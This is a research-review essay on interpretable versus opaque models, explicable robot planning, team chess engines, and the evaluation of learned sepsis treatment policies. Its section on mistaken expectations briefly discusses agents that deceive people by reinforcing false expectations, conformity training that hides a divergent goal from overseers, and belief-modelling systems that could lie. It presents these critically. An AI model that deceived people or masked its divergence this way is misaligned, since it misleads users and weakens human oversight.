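In the third step, the analyst responds to the noise. Analysts usually fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest, and they switch to a simpler class of models if it does much worse on the test data. Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four data sets by reversing more and more of the labels. As they did so, the gap between training and test results widened for trees of a fixed depth, and shallower trees did better in the tests.

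Finally, a simpler class contains a larger share of near-best models, because allowing trees one more level adds many more bad trees than good ones. Semenova and colleagues prove this for decision trees under certain conditions. They also computed this share on 19 data sets, for trees of up to seven levels or linear models with up to four variables, and it fell as the models became more complex. The analyst therefore ends up with a class in which good models are relatively common, and an even simpler good model probably exists.

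A high Rashomon ratio in the fourth step doesn't show that the models are accurate. The Rashomon set contains the models that perform nearly as well as the best in their own class, so a class of uniformly poor models also has a high ratio. The evidence for accuracy comes from the third step, where the simpler class did better on new data. But models in the simpler class may still be too complex to read. For example, an analyst could follow the argument correctly by cutting a committee of 500 trees to 100, which is still too many for anyone to read.

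Noise also seems to enlarge the Rashomon set when the model class stays the same. When Semenova and colleagues flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 data sets, the number of near-best trees of depth four rose on average. They say this connection rests mostly on experiments like this one, without a tight theory.

### How often simple models keep up

The 2019 paper covered 52 public data sets, 38 for predicting categories and 14 for predicting numbers. All or part of the same pattern appeared in every data set as the models became more complex. At first, the error of the best model fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed about level or rose. Later, added complexity hardly changed the error, and the ratio dropped steeply.

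Semenova and colleagues also compared five standard methods on the 38 classification sets, from logistic regression and single trees to large ensembles of trees. The methods' results were within about 5% of each other when the ratio was large, but when it was small, they were sometimes similar and sometimes far apart. Counting results within 5% as similar is generous, though, and a hospital might well care about a gap that size.

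The credit-scoring company FICO released loan data for a competition on explaining opaque models. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that an eight-layer neural network correctly predicted 72.2% of the defaults and repayments in this data. A decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. The most accurate of the methods compared, at 73.8%, was an interpretable model that combines several small risk scores.

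Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this to reply to Breiman, who thought that many good models can exist for the same data and that accurate models generally had to be complex. She argues that these two observations are incompatible, because where many good models exist, some of them will be simple. Her claim requires that the outcomes be noisy enough to produce many good models and that the simple class be able to approximate the complex one.

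Whether simple models lose accuracy therefore depends largely on what counts as simple. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a carefully optimised tree or a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable. She thinks Breiman had in mind only straight-line formulas and the trees that 1980s computers could find, which often do lose accuracy. Her experience began with predicting manhole fires in New York from old electrical records and repair tickets. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression there, and engineers who could follow the simpler model helped correct the data.

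Newer comparisons support her in part. She writes that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, but *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tasks with tabular data, found that recent networks match or beat ensembles of boosted trees, long the usual choice. Both kinds of model are opaque, so the result does not show how readable models compare. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model that allows for interactions between variables. It ranked in the top third of about 30 methods, though some opaque methods may still be ahead. The type of readable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found a predictable ranking when the target was a number, with additive models and formulas found by search at the top.

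### Simple rules in an unstable world

Psychologists who study rules of thumb have a separate argument for simplicity. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, base it on a standard breakdown of prediction error:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

If we fit the same kind of model many times, each time to a fresh sample, its bias is the distance between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance measures how much its predictions scatter around that average. If the right answer is 10, a rule of thumb that always predicts 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its average squared error, apart from noise, is 4. A flexible model may be right on average, but if its predictions have a variance of 9 when it has only 20 cases to learn from, its error is 9 and the rule of thumb is more accurate. With 200 cases, the variance falls to 0.9 and the flexible model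 has the lower error. Bias and variance correspond roughly to the approximation and estimation error that Dziugaite and colleagues use.

One such rule, "take-the-best", decides which of two cities is larger by using the most reliable clue that distinguishes them and ignoring the rest. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) tested it on 20 data sets of similar comparisons. On the data used for fitting, multiple regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%.

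The best-known example in finance is the rule of dividing money equally among all assets. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared this rule with 14 more elaborate models on seven data sets, and none was consistently better. The classic optimal method needs an average return and a variance for each asset, plus a covariance for each pair, or 350 estimates for 25 assets. Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split.

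Instability adds to the argument from noise, because no market stays the same for 250 years. In a stable market, an investor could in principle wait for enough data, but in a changing one, old data lose their relevance as new data arrive, so the variance never goes away. The equal split has no estimates that can go out of date. Dimitriadis and colleagues report a related advantage for additive models when the test data differ systematically from the training data. But a simple rule's bias can also matter, and the rule performs worse than a flexible model when data are plentiful and conditions are steady.

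### Problems with few good models

Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language. If a photograph contains a chair, "chair" is always the right label, so a complex model has little noise to overfit. Rudin and colleagues add that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the labels without noise. But low noise does not always make the set small. Almost any method can read the handwritten digits in a well-known test collection, because the digits look so different from one another.

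Images also fail to meet Rudin's other condition. A single pixel means little, so a short rule about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Short rules can also fail on tabular data if the outcome depends on many variables acting together. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy on such data, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data in general, particularly small tables.

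How noisy a problem is depends on what people have recorded. A patient's return to hospital may look largely random in a table with twenty columns, but less random when the scans and nurses' notes are included. A simple model that matches a complex one on the table may therefore fall behind if richer data are collected.

The theory also helps explain why distillation can reduce accuracy. A trained network's recorded actions are noise-free labels from a complicated function. Rudin and colleagues conclude that imitating a previously chosen model generally involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, even if fitting a simple model to the original data would not.

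The theorems rest partly on assumptions that nobody can check, so comparing simple and complex policies directly is safer than inferring from noise that they will perform equally well. Rudin and colleagues recommend fitting opaque models first to find out what accuracy is achievable, then trying to match it with a modern interpretable method.

### From single predictions to sequences of decisions

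Almost all of this evidence concerns single predictions, where a mistake about one patient does not change the next patient. The main difficulty of sequential decisions is that a policy's mistakes can change the situations it faces later. Even the equal-split rule avoids this difficulty, because a small investor's choices don't move next month's prices.

Two policies can agree on 99% of decisions and still differ greatly in value. Suppose a simple policy copies a good one but errs at 1% of steps, in runs of 100 steps. An average run loses one step if each mistake spoils only its own step, but about 37 if the first mistake spoils everything that follows.

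The third step of the noise argument is also harder to apply to policies. An analyst can test a predictor on patients held back from training, but medical records give only an uncertain estimate of an untried policy's value. This uncertainty makes overfitting more dangerous, which favours simple policies, but it also makes it harder to confirm that a simple policy is as good as a complex one. The theorems of Semenova and colleagues cover only prediction.

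Simple policies can also be nearly optimal for reasons other than noise. Kinská and colleagues found small trees with a tool that worked from exact models, so noisy data cannot explain the trees' size. In those models, many of the choices hardly mattered.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) computed an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then trained 100 neural networks to copy it, each from a different random starting point. They calculated every situation each network could reach and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always finished the five jobs. Yet some networks relied more on the fuel level and others on the taxi's position.

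Gross and colleagues then gave five of these networks longer tasks. With seven jobs, the chance of finishing ranged from 0 to 1 across the networks, and with nine jobs all five failed. So networks that behave identically on one task can behave differently on another, and we cannot use a perfect test result to decide which network to trust when conditions change.

The experiment does not test whether a simple policy can replace a complex one. Gross and colleagues did not look for simpler policies, and they required identical behaviour, which rules out a tree that takes a different route but arrives almost as often. A definition based on near-equal value would include such a tree. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) comes closer to that definition by comparing how often near-optimal policies visit each state and take each action there. It also finds that having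 many good policies, which helps a designer find a readable one, can make an opaque one very hard to audit from outside.

### Can knowledge alone settle the conflict?

Many philosophers hold that choosing between accuracy and interpretability requires a moral judgement, since either choice exposes people to some risk of error. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, reply that the choice can often be made on epistemic grounds, by asking only what helps us form true beliefs. They note that writers on both sides, including London in his defence of accuracy, tend to assume the trade-off exists, though they know of no proof.

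Under one definition, there is a trade-off between two aims if and only if they cannot both be satisfied and the choice is hard, meaning that each option is better than the other in some relevant respect.

The noise argument removes the first condition in some cases. Grote and Buchholz cite COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict reoffending. Rudin matched its accuracy with three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes. For medical images, Grote and Buchholz suggest a hybrid model, a neural network that compares parts of a mammogram with typical examples it has learned, so that a radiologist can recognise the reasons for its output. Its accuracy is close to the best available. They admit, however, that "interpretable" means something different here, since the model is still a deep network.

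AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example of the second condition failing. Scientists would like to understand how proteins fold, but for now they mainly want accurate predictions, so the more accurate model is preferable. This preference depends on laboratories being able to test a predicted shape by experiment before relying on it, whereas a doctor cannot try out a recommendation without treating the patient.

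The choice is harder when the interpretable model really does worse. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model scored 0.917 and an additive model 0.900 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For every 1,000 such pairs, the opaque model puts 17 more in the right order. The paper leans towards keeping the opaque model and adding explanations. On its data sets, these explanations lost little of what the additive model would have shown.

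Grote and Buchholz could reply that a better additive model might close the gap. If it doesn't, they could ask how the ranking will be used. When only accurate ranking matters, the opaque model is better, and choosing it requires no moral judgement. When a doctor has to catch the model's mistakes, experiments could show whether doctors make fewer errors with the readable model. That is still a factual question, though Grote and Buchholz doubt that existing studies answer it.

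But suppose experiments show that the opaque model leads to slightly better results, while the readable one lets patients challenge decisions about them. We could not work out how to weigh these benefits against each other by learning more about accuracy. The imaginary hospital choosing between the card and the network faces this choice if the network's survival advantage is real. Grote and Buchholz allow that some cases may have no epistemic solution, and they limit their analysis to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Their argument is convincing where people already agree on what the model is for, but in medicine and criminal justice the model's purpose is often part of the dispute.

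## Acting as people expect, at some cost in efficiency

People can often work with a machine whose reasoning they cannot follow, as long as it does what they expect. Passengers don't need to read a car's decision tree if the car signals, changes lane gradually and keeps its distance. A self-driving car with precise sensors might safely cut across a lane in one sharp movement, but a passenger who imagines a human driver trying this would think it reckless. By changing lane gradually instead, the car can give up some efficiency to avoid alarming the passenger.

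### The agent's model and the observer's model

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, trace this kind of surprise to a difference between two models. The agent plans with its own model, M_R, which contains its possible actions, their effects and their costs. The observer has a model of the agent, M_H, which may be wrong on any of these points. The observer expects the plan that is cheapest according to M_H. (A plan is a series of actions leading to a goal, and does the job of a policy when chance plays no part.) The agent chooses the plan π that minimises

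c(π) + w × δ(π, π_H)

Here c(π) is the cost of the plan in the agent's own model, π_H is the plan the observer expects, δ is the distance between the two plans, and w is the weight on that distance. Kulkarni and colleagues add the two terms without a weight, so w is effectively 1. The agent can't always copy π_H, because the observer may expect a plan that is impossible or whose cost is far too high.

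Suppose a robot has to bring a laptop and a cup of coffee to someone's desk. Carrying both in one trip takes 6 minutes, and making two trips takes 10. The observer expects two trips. A simple measure of the distance between two plans is the share of their actions that appear in only one of them. Both plans include loading and unloading each item and driving to the desk, which makes five shared actions. Only the expected plan includes driving back to the kitchen, so the distance is 1/6. The robot chooses the plan with the lower score, which is the time in minutes plus w times the distance from the expected plan. If w is 12, one trip scores 6 + 12/6 = 8 and two trips score 10, so the robot makes one trip. If w is 30, one trip scores 11, so the robot makes two.

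This measure ignores the order of the actions. A car that changes lanes before signalling performs the same actions as one that signals first, so the distance between their plans is zero. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore add a measure that compares the situations in the two plans step by step, and another that compares which actions make later ones possible. They ask people to mark each action in a set of plans as explicable or not, and fit a statistical model that predicts these marks from the three distances. The planner then searches for increasingly explicable plans within a cost limit.

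In their first study, 20 licensed drivers marked the actions of a simulated car and answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. The majority answers became M_H. For example, all 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. Ten people then rated plans for 13 new problems, and on every problem they gave the explicable plan a higher average score than the optimal one. In six of the 13 problems, the explicable plan was as efficient as the optimal one, because several plans were equally efficient and the car only had to pick the one people expected.

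In a second study, nine people rated a real robot's plans for eight delivery tasks and again favoured the explicable ones. Whenever there was a cup to deliver, the explicable plan needed extra trips. These were probably not a loss, because a cup on a shared tray can tip over onto the electronics. M_H included a penalty for that risk, but the robot's own cost measure seems to have left it out. People's expectations can contain information about the goal that the designer forgot to include.

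### Correcting the observer's model

The agent can also keep its efficient plan and change what the observer believes. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) imagine a robot searching a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on a map from before the disaster, so the commander expects a route that rubble now blocks. They define an explanation as a set of corrections, E, to the commander's model, M_H. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model, M_H + E.

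The robot could send every correction it has, but many would be irrelevant to the route. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan appear optimal to the commander. It often has to include both that the chosen passage is open and that the expected one is blocked. But a minimal explanation of a later plan can make an earlier plan look wrong again.

Chakraborti and colleagues first asked people to play the robot and explain routes to a teammate with an outdated map. The 12 participants who could say as much as they liked mostly sent all the differences between the maps. The ten who were asked to be brief mostly sent minimally complete explanations. In a second study, 27 people played the commander and each judged whether the robot's route was optimal on 12 maps. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking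 for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly.

Participants asked for explanations less often when the route was already optimal on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route. People are not perfect planners, so the best plan according to someone's own model may not be the one they have in mind.

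Explanations also take up the listener's time, and *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) warns that they may be of little use to non-experts who understand the task very differently from the robot. A robot can limit this burden by explaining only surprising actions. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), the robot explains its next action only if that action doesn't follow from the user's order, from actions that usually go together, or from what the user has seen the robot do before. For example, if it unexpectedly heads for the dishwasher, it explains that the door is closed and that it is going to open it.

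### Setting the balance

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches. Their method, MEGA, chooses a plan and an explanation together. The plan must look optimal to the observer once the explanation has been given, and among the pairs that meet this condition MEGA picks the one that minimises

|E| + α × (C(π) − C*)

where |E| is the number of corrections, C(π) is the plan's cost in the agent's own model, and C* is the cost of the cheapest plan. When α is zero, wasted effort doesn't count, so the agent acts as expected and explains as little as possible. When α is high, the agent follows its optimal plan and gives the shortest explanation that justifies it. Some explanation may be necessary even at zero, because the plan the observer expects may be impossible.

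In their example, an upgrade allows a Mars rover to carry all its samples at once. A Martian spying on the rover still has an older, very cautious model of it, in which the rover must collect soil and rock and report on both before it takes a photograph. Once at the right spot, the rover needs only to take the picture, but the Martian expects a plan with six actions. Justifying the efficient plan can take up to six corrections, depending on the problem. With α at zero, the rover goes through the whole routine, and at about 1 it switches to the efficient plan and gives the smallest complete explanation. The search is slow because every step considers a different model. For one rover problem, the computing time rose from under 2 seconds with two differences between the models to almost 18 minutes with ten.

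The game with 27 players also included routes that matched the player's map and balanced routes in between. These are the averages:

| Route | Corrections needed | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Fully expected | 0 | 16 |

If these figures all described one problem, the robot would take the fully expected route for α below 0.13, the balanced route for α between 0.13 and 0.5, and its optimal route above that. The fully expected route costs almost three times as much as the optimal one, and a single correction removes about 70% of the extra cost. The comparison is rough, since the averages come from different sets of cases. Players asked about the balanced routes as often as about the optimal ones, because both looked wrong at first.

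The value of α reflects only the robot's costs, and Chakraborti and colleagues say that it should also take account of the listener's effort. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats each correction as an action with its own cost, which could include that effort. In the paper's rescue example, a move costs 10 and going through a door costs 20. If each correction costs 1, the robot takes the shortest route, eight moves costing 80, and explains two changes to the map, for a total of 82. If each correction costs 100, the same plan would cost 280, so the robot instead opens a door and takes a route that costs 100 but needs only one correction, for a total of 200. The commander had thought that the door was locked, and seeing the robot open it corrects this belief without an explanation.

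### Learning what people expect

These methods assume that the agent knows M_H, but usually nobody can write it down. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search*, learn people's expectations from feedback, and extend the approach from fixed plans to policies in a world with chance. The policy maximises

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ × explicability score

The first term is the policy's value, and λ sets the weight given to the observer's expectations. The explicability score compares how likely each course of events is under the policy with how likely the observer thinks it is. It is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is zero when the two distributions match and falls as the difference grows.

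What people expect depends both on how they think the world works and on what they think the agent should be aiming for. Gong and Zhang do not try to separate these. They show people pairs of short clips and ask which is more expected, then fit a function u that gives a number to each action in each state. If the numbers in the two clips add up to U₁ and U₂, the predicted probability that someone finds the first clip more expected is

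exp(U₁) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, this probability is 73%. During training, the program adds λu to the ordinary reward, along with terms that favour some randomness.

Gong and Zhang first tested the method with artificial observers who wrongly believed that the agent slips on ice and copes easily with sand. On a map where the agent could get stuck in sand, the learned policy avoided it, although the observers expected the agent to cross. An agent using a rival method, which multiplied the probabilities from two separately learned policies, got stuck on this map. On a second map, where sand only slowed the agent, the learned policy crossed it as expected. Its average return there was 92.4, against 93.3 for a policy trained without regard to expectations.

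They then tested it with people, in a simulated car on a sleety road when the car in front suddenly slows down. Braking works poorly on sleet, so changing lane at once earns the most reward. However, 12 of 14 participants expected the brakes to work well. Eleven new participants rated three policies from 1 to 10:

| Policy | What the car does | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable policy search | Brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 |
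| Trained on expectations alone | Brakes and stays in lane, coming dangerously close | 5.9 |
| Trained on reward alone | Changes lane at once | 5.0 |

The differences were statistically significant (p = 0.037), but there were only 11 raters, and the ratings measured what people liked rather than how often cars crash. The reward was based on the earlier participants' views on what matters in driving, such as distance from the car in front. So the new participants rated lowest the policy that did best by those priorities, probably because they too overestimated the brakes.

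A weighted sum can be dangerous, because with a large enough λ the benefit of meeting expectations outweighs any loss, even a crash. It is safer to pick the most expected of the ε-optimal policies, because the loss then cannot exceed ε. The cost limit in Kulkarni and colleagues' search works similarly. Expected behaviour can also be unsafe, so *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) lets the designer set a safety bound that the plan must respect. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) addresses safety during learning, when the agent can already cause harm.

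### Revealing a goal and meeting an expectation

Research on robot motion by Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguishes predictable from legible movement. As Kulkarni and colleagues describe it, predictable motion follows the straightforward path to a goal the observer knows, while legible motion shows an observer who does not know the goal which one the robot is heading for.

When a robot reaches for one of two cups side by side on a table, a person who has asked for the left one expects its hand to go straight there. Someone who doesn't know which cup the robot is reaching for can't tell from a straight movement until the hand is quite close. Swinging the hand out to the left first shows the goal earlier, but the path is longer and looks odd to the person who asked for that cup. A robot may therefore have to move less predictably to make its goal more legible.

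Explicable planning extends predictability from movements to whole tasks. This is harder because people share a simple rule for movements, roughly that hands and robots go in straight lines, but have no such rule for tasks such as searching a building. Legibility has also been extended to whole tasks, as in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026).

An agent's behaviour can also tell observers something about the world, which changes what they expect next. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, showed 60 people the schedule of a taxi that had to collect four guests, one guest at a time. Distant guests paid double. The participants learned that it was early morning, which led them to assume light traffic, but traffic was in fact heavy. Each participant saw one of three schedules:

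| Schedule | Guests collected | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Two distant, two nearby | 5.2 |
| Fully expected in light traffic | Four distant | −2.4 |
| Allows for changing beliefs | One distant, then three nearby | 4.2 |

The third schedule was designed on the assumption that people would revise their beliefs as they watched, and they did. Once the taxi started choosing nearby guests, participants concluded that traffic was heavy, and its later choices made sense to them. The optimal schedule switched between distant and nearby guests, and participants disagreed about the traffic. The fully expected schedule lost money and gave people a false belief about the roads.

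### When the observer is also a partner

In the experiments so far, people only watched and judged. If they also have to act, surprising behaviour can make the result worse. A chess engine's best move may depend on a follow-up that only an engine would find. Suppose one move gives a 95% chance of winning if the engine also makes the next move, but only 40% if a beginner does. Another move gives 80% with the engine and 70% with the beginner. An engine that plays alone should choose the first move. If a coin toss decides which of them moves next, the second move is better because its average chance of winning is 75%, compared with 67.5% for the first.

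Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested this in two team versions of chess. In the tag team version, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the partners may not consult. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. The weak partner was Maia, a program trained to imitate human players at about the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. The opposing team always paired another copy of Maia with Leela, a superhuman engine modelled on AlphaZero.

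Hamade and colleagues built three strong partners. Tree looks ahead using only Maia's judgement of moves and positions. Expector works out who might make the next two moves and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. Attuned is a version of Leela with extra training on 10,000 team games. Each figure below is a win-share, the percentage of games won, with a draw counting as half a win. Each covers at least 1,000 games, and 50% means an even match. The last column shows how the engines built for the tag team did against Leela in ordinary chess, without partners.

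| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three engines were much weaker than Leela when playing alone, but they beat it when each side had a weak partner. They took the partner's likely moves into account, which Leela did not. Their weakness was not what made them good partners, since teams with Maia, the weakest engine and the one most similar to its partner, lost badly.

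In the tag team games, Expector's moves reduced its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Expector's partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Some of this difference came from traps that Expector set and the other side's Maia fell into. A version that only set traps won 62.5% of its games, and a version that only tried to help its partner still beat Leela, winning 57%.

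Compatibility also depended on how well Expector could predict its partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, which plays at a similar level but in a different style, Expector's share fell to 44%. Its median share was 53.3% when it had only a general Maia model to predict 23 partner programs that each imitated a particular human player. No humans played in these experiments, so it is unknown whether real players would benefit as much.

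The chess results change how we should measure the efficiency lost by acting as people expect. A policy is optimal only for a given model of the world, and when a partner shares the task, that model should include the partner's responses. Leela's moves are close to optimal when Leela also makes the next move, but not in the team game, so Expector gives up nothing by playing differently. The same may hold when a robot works with a surgeon, or when a driver must take over from a car. The taxi did lose efficiency, because its observers had no part in the work and their surprise did not affect the fares.

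Much of explicable planning falls between these cases. Gong and Zhang, for example, treat the person as an onlooker but justify the explicability term by citing trust and teamwork. The weight λ then represents benefits that the model omits. If designers can measure how people respond to the agent, they can include those responses in the model and calculate the value of meeting expectations instead of choosing a weight by hand.

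### Mistaken expectations and hidden reasons

The most obvious objection is that people may expect the wrong thing. A bound on safety or lost value can stop an agent from acting disastrously on a mistaken expectation, but it doesn't correct the mistake. Gong and Zhang assume that people's false beliefs do not easily change as they watch the agent. This is plausible for ingrained habits such as trusting the brakes. But in the taxi study, people changed their minds when the schedule gave them reason to. An agent that always conforms withholds this evidence and can preserve the false belief that makes conforming inefficient. Kulkarni and colleagues note that an agent could deceive people by reinforcing their wrong expectations.

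Expectations can also be prejudiced. Suppose a shop's security robot learns from the staff which patrols they expect, and the staff expect guards to follow customers from a certain minority. The robot would earn a higher score for following those customers, because the researchers score behaviour by how expected it is and do not consider fairness. A safety bound would not prevent this unless it included a fairness requirement.

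It also matters whose expectations count. In the study of the simulated car, Kulkarni and colleagues included only licensed drivers, took the majority's answers as what people expect, and left out two questions on which opinion was divided. That is reasonable for deciding when to signal, but less so when the people affected by a policy are not the people who observe it, as with the shop's customers.

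A further objection is that familiar behaviour shows little about how an agent decides. In Gross and colleagues' simulation, 82 networks drove a taxi identically but relied on different information, and some failed when the task grew longer. A surprising action is often the first sign that an agent's model or goal differs from what people assume, and gives them a reason to check. Training an agent to avoid surprising people can remove this warning without correcting the difference.

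The weighted objective makes this problem worse in one respect. An agent that balances expectations against reward will conform when doing so loses little reward and depart from expectations when a lot of reward is at stake, as Gong and Zhang's agent did when it avoided the sand. Each choice is sensible on its own, but an agent that has behaved normally for months will first surprise people in an emergency, when they have the least time to work out whether it is making a mistake.

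Gong and Zhang accept that real use would require the system to explain why it sometimes ignores what people want. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) likewise treats explanation and expected behaviour as complementary, since both narrow the gap between the agent's model and the user's. Explanation also carries a risk, because a system that can model people's beliefs can use that ability to lie to them, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out. An honest explanation is most useful before an emergency. Passengers who learn at the start of a journey that the brakes work poorly on sleet will expect the car to steer rather than brake.

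## What an optimum is worth when the model or the goal is uncertain

An optimal policy is not necessarily one that people should follow. The argument for doubt has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A policy is optimal only relative to a model, which supplies the probabilities, and an objective, which supplies the rewards.
2. In many settings, people have good grounds to doubt both.
3. A policy that is optimal for a mistaken model or objective can do worse than its rivals by the correct one.
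4. So in those settings, the fact that a policy is optimal gives only a limited reason to follow it.

The first premise is true by definition, and the second needs evidence in each field. The imaginary patient who is either well or ill illustrates the third. When the medication worked less often than the model assumed, "treat only when ill" did worse than "never treat". But the difference was only 0.18 points for a patient who started well, so the strength of the argument depends on how large the errors are. The conclusion also applies to simple policies, because someone who picks a dose threshold for a card relies on a model and an objective too. The argument therefore supports giving a small measured lead for the network less weight than it seems to deserve, but it doesn't show that the card is better than the network.

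The optimal policy can also depend on whether success is measured for an individual or for a population. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes many copies of a program that all face the same choice in each round. One action is right in 80% of rounds and the other in 20%, and copies that choose wrongly disappear. A single copy does best by always taking the first action, but if every copy does this, they all disappear the first time the second action is right. The population grows fastest when 80% of copies take the first action and 20% take the second, although this lowers each copy's chance of choosing correctly from 80% to 68%. Similarly, hospitals that all install the same policy share its mistakes.

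### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Errors in estimated values do not cancel out when someone picks the policy with the highest estimate. Suppose a hospital compares ten policies and, unknown to anyone, 80% of patients would survive under each of them. The hospital estimates each survival rate from records, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Any single estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of the ten is almost certain to be too high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's estimate averages

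80 + 2 × 1.54 = 83.1

where 1.54 is the average of the largest of ten draws from a standard bell curve. With 100 policies, 1.54 becomes 2.51, and the winner appears to save 85% of patients. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Picking the policy with the highest estimate may still be the best choice if all the estimates are equally reliable. If they are not, this rule favors the policies with the least reliable estimates. Suppose the hospital compares ten cards and ten networks, all of which would save 80% of patients. The estimates have a standard error of 1 percentage point for the cards and 4 points for the networks, because the networks depart further from current practice. The policy with the highest estimate will nearly always be a network, with an estimated survival rate of about 86%. Re-estimating its survival rate on new patients removes this overstatement, but not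 errors that the old and new records share.

### Learned treatment policies for sepsis

In 2018 a team at Imperial College London presented the AI Clinician, a learned policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the team trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, divided into four-hour blocks. In each block the system assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment. Its reward was 90-day survival. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* reports that patients whose doses were closest to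 its recommendations survived most often.

Nobody had treated patients by this policy, so the team had to estimate its value from records of what doctors did. The usual method, importance sampling, reweights the recorded patients to resemble patients under the new policy. Each patient's weight is a product over all treatment steps:

w = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

The fraction divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that doctors would. If the new policy always recommends a single treatment, one mismatch makes a patient's weight zero. If doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time at each step, only about one patient in 8,192 matches at all 13 steps, and that patient has a weight of 8,192.

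Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, tried such methods on a policy they had learned from sepsis records in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients received any weight. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Even when the policy always chose the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 patients received weight. One version of the method ranked "never treat" above both the learned policy and the doctors' own practice, because the patients who matched "never treat" were well enough to need neither treatment.

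A more direct check plots deaths against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, but Gottesman and colleagues found much the same curve for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were so small that the gap mainly reflected the dose received. The AI Clinician's result about matching doses comes from the same kind of comparison, so it is weak evidence for its policy on its own.

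Calculating the value from a model of the patients, instead of reweighting them, gave steadier but implausible results. On the study's scale, the doctors' practice was worth about 30, and a policy under which everyone survived would be worth about 50. The learned policy scored about 70, which would require every patient to survive and to leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time. The program had chosen the policy that scored highest in this same model, so it probably favoured treatments whose effects the model overestimated. The policy also changed when Gottesman and colleagues regrouped the patients into 100 states from new random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments.

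Jeter and colleagues raised related criticisms of the AI Clinician, including that giving no drugs usually scored higher than doctors' practice in their analysis. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply that this estimate covers only the healthiest patients. The AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so untreated patients cannot explain its score. Komorowski and colleagues had also limited it to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

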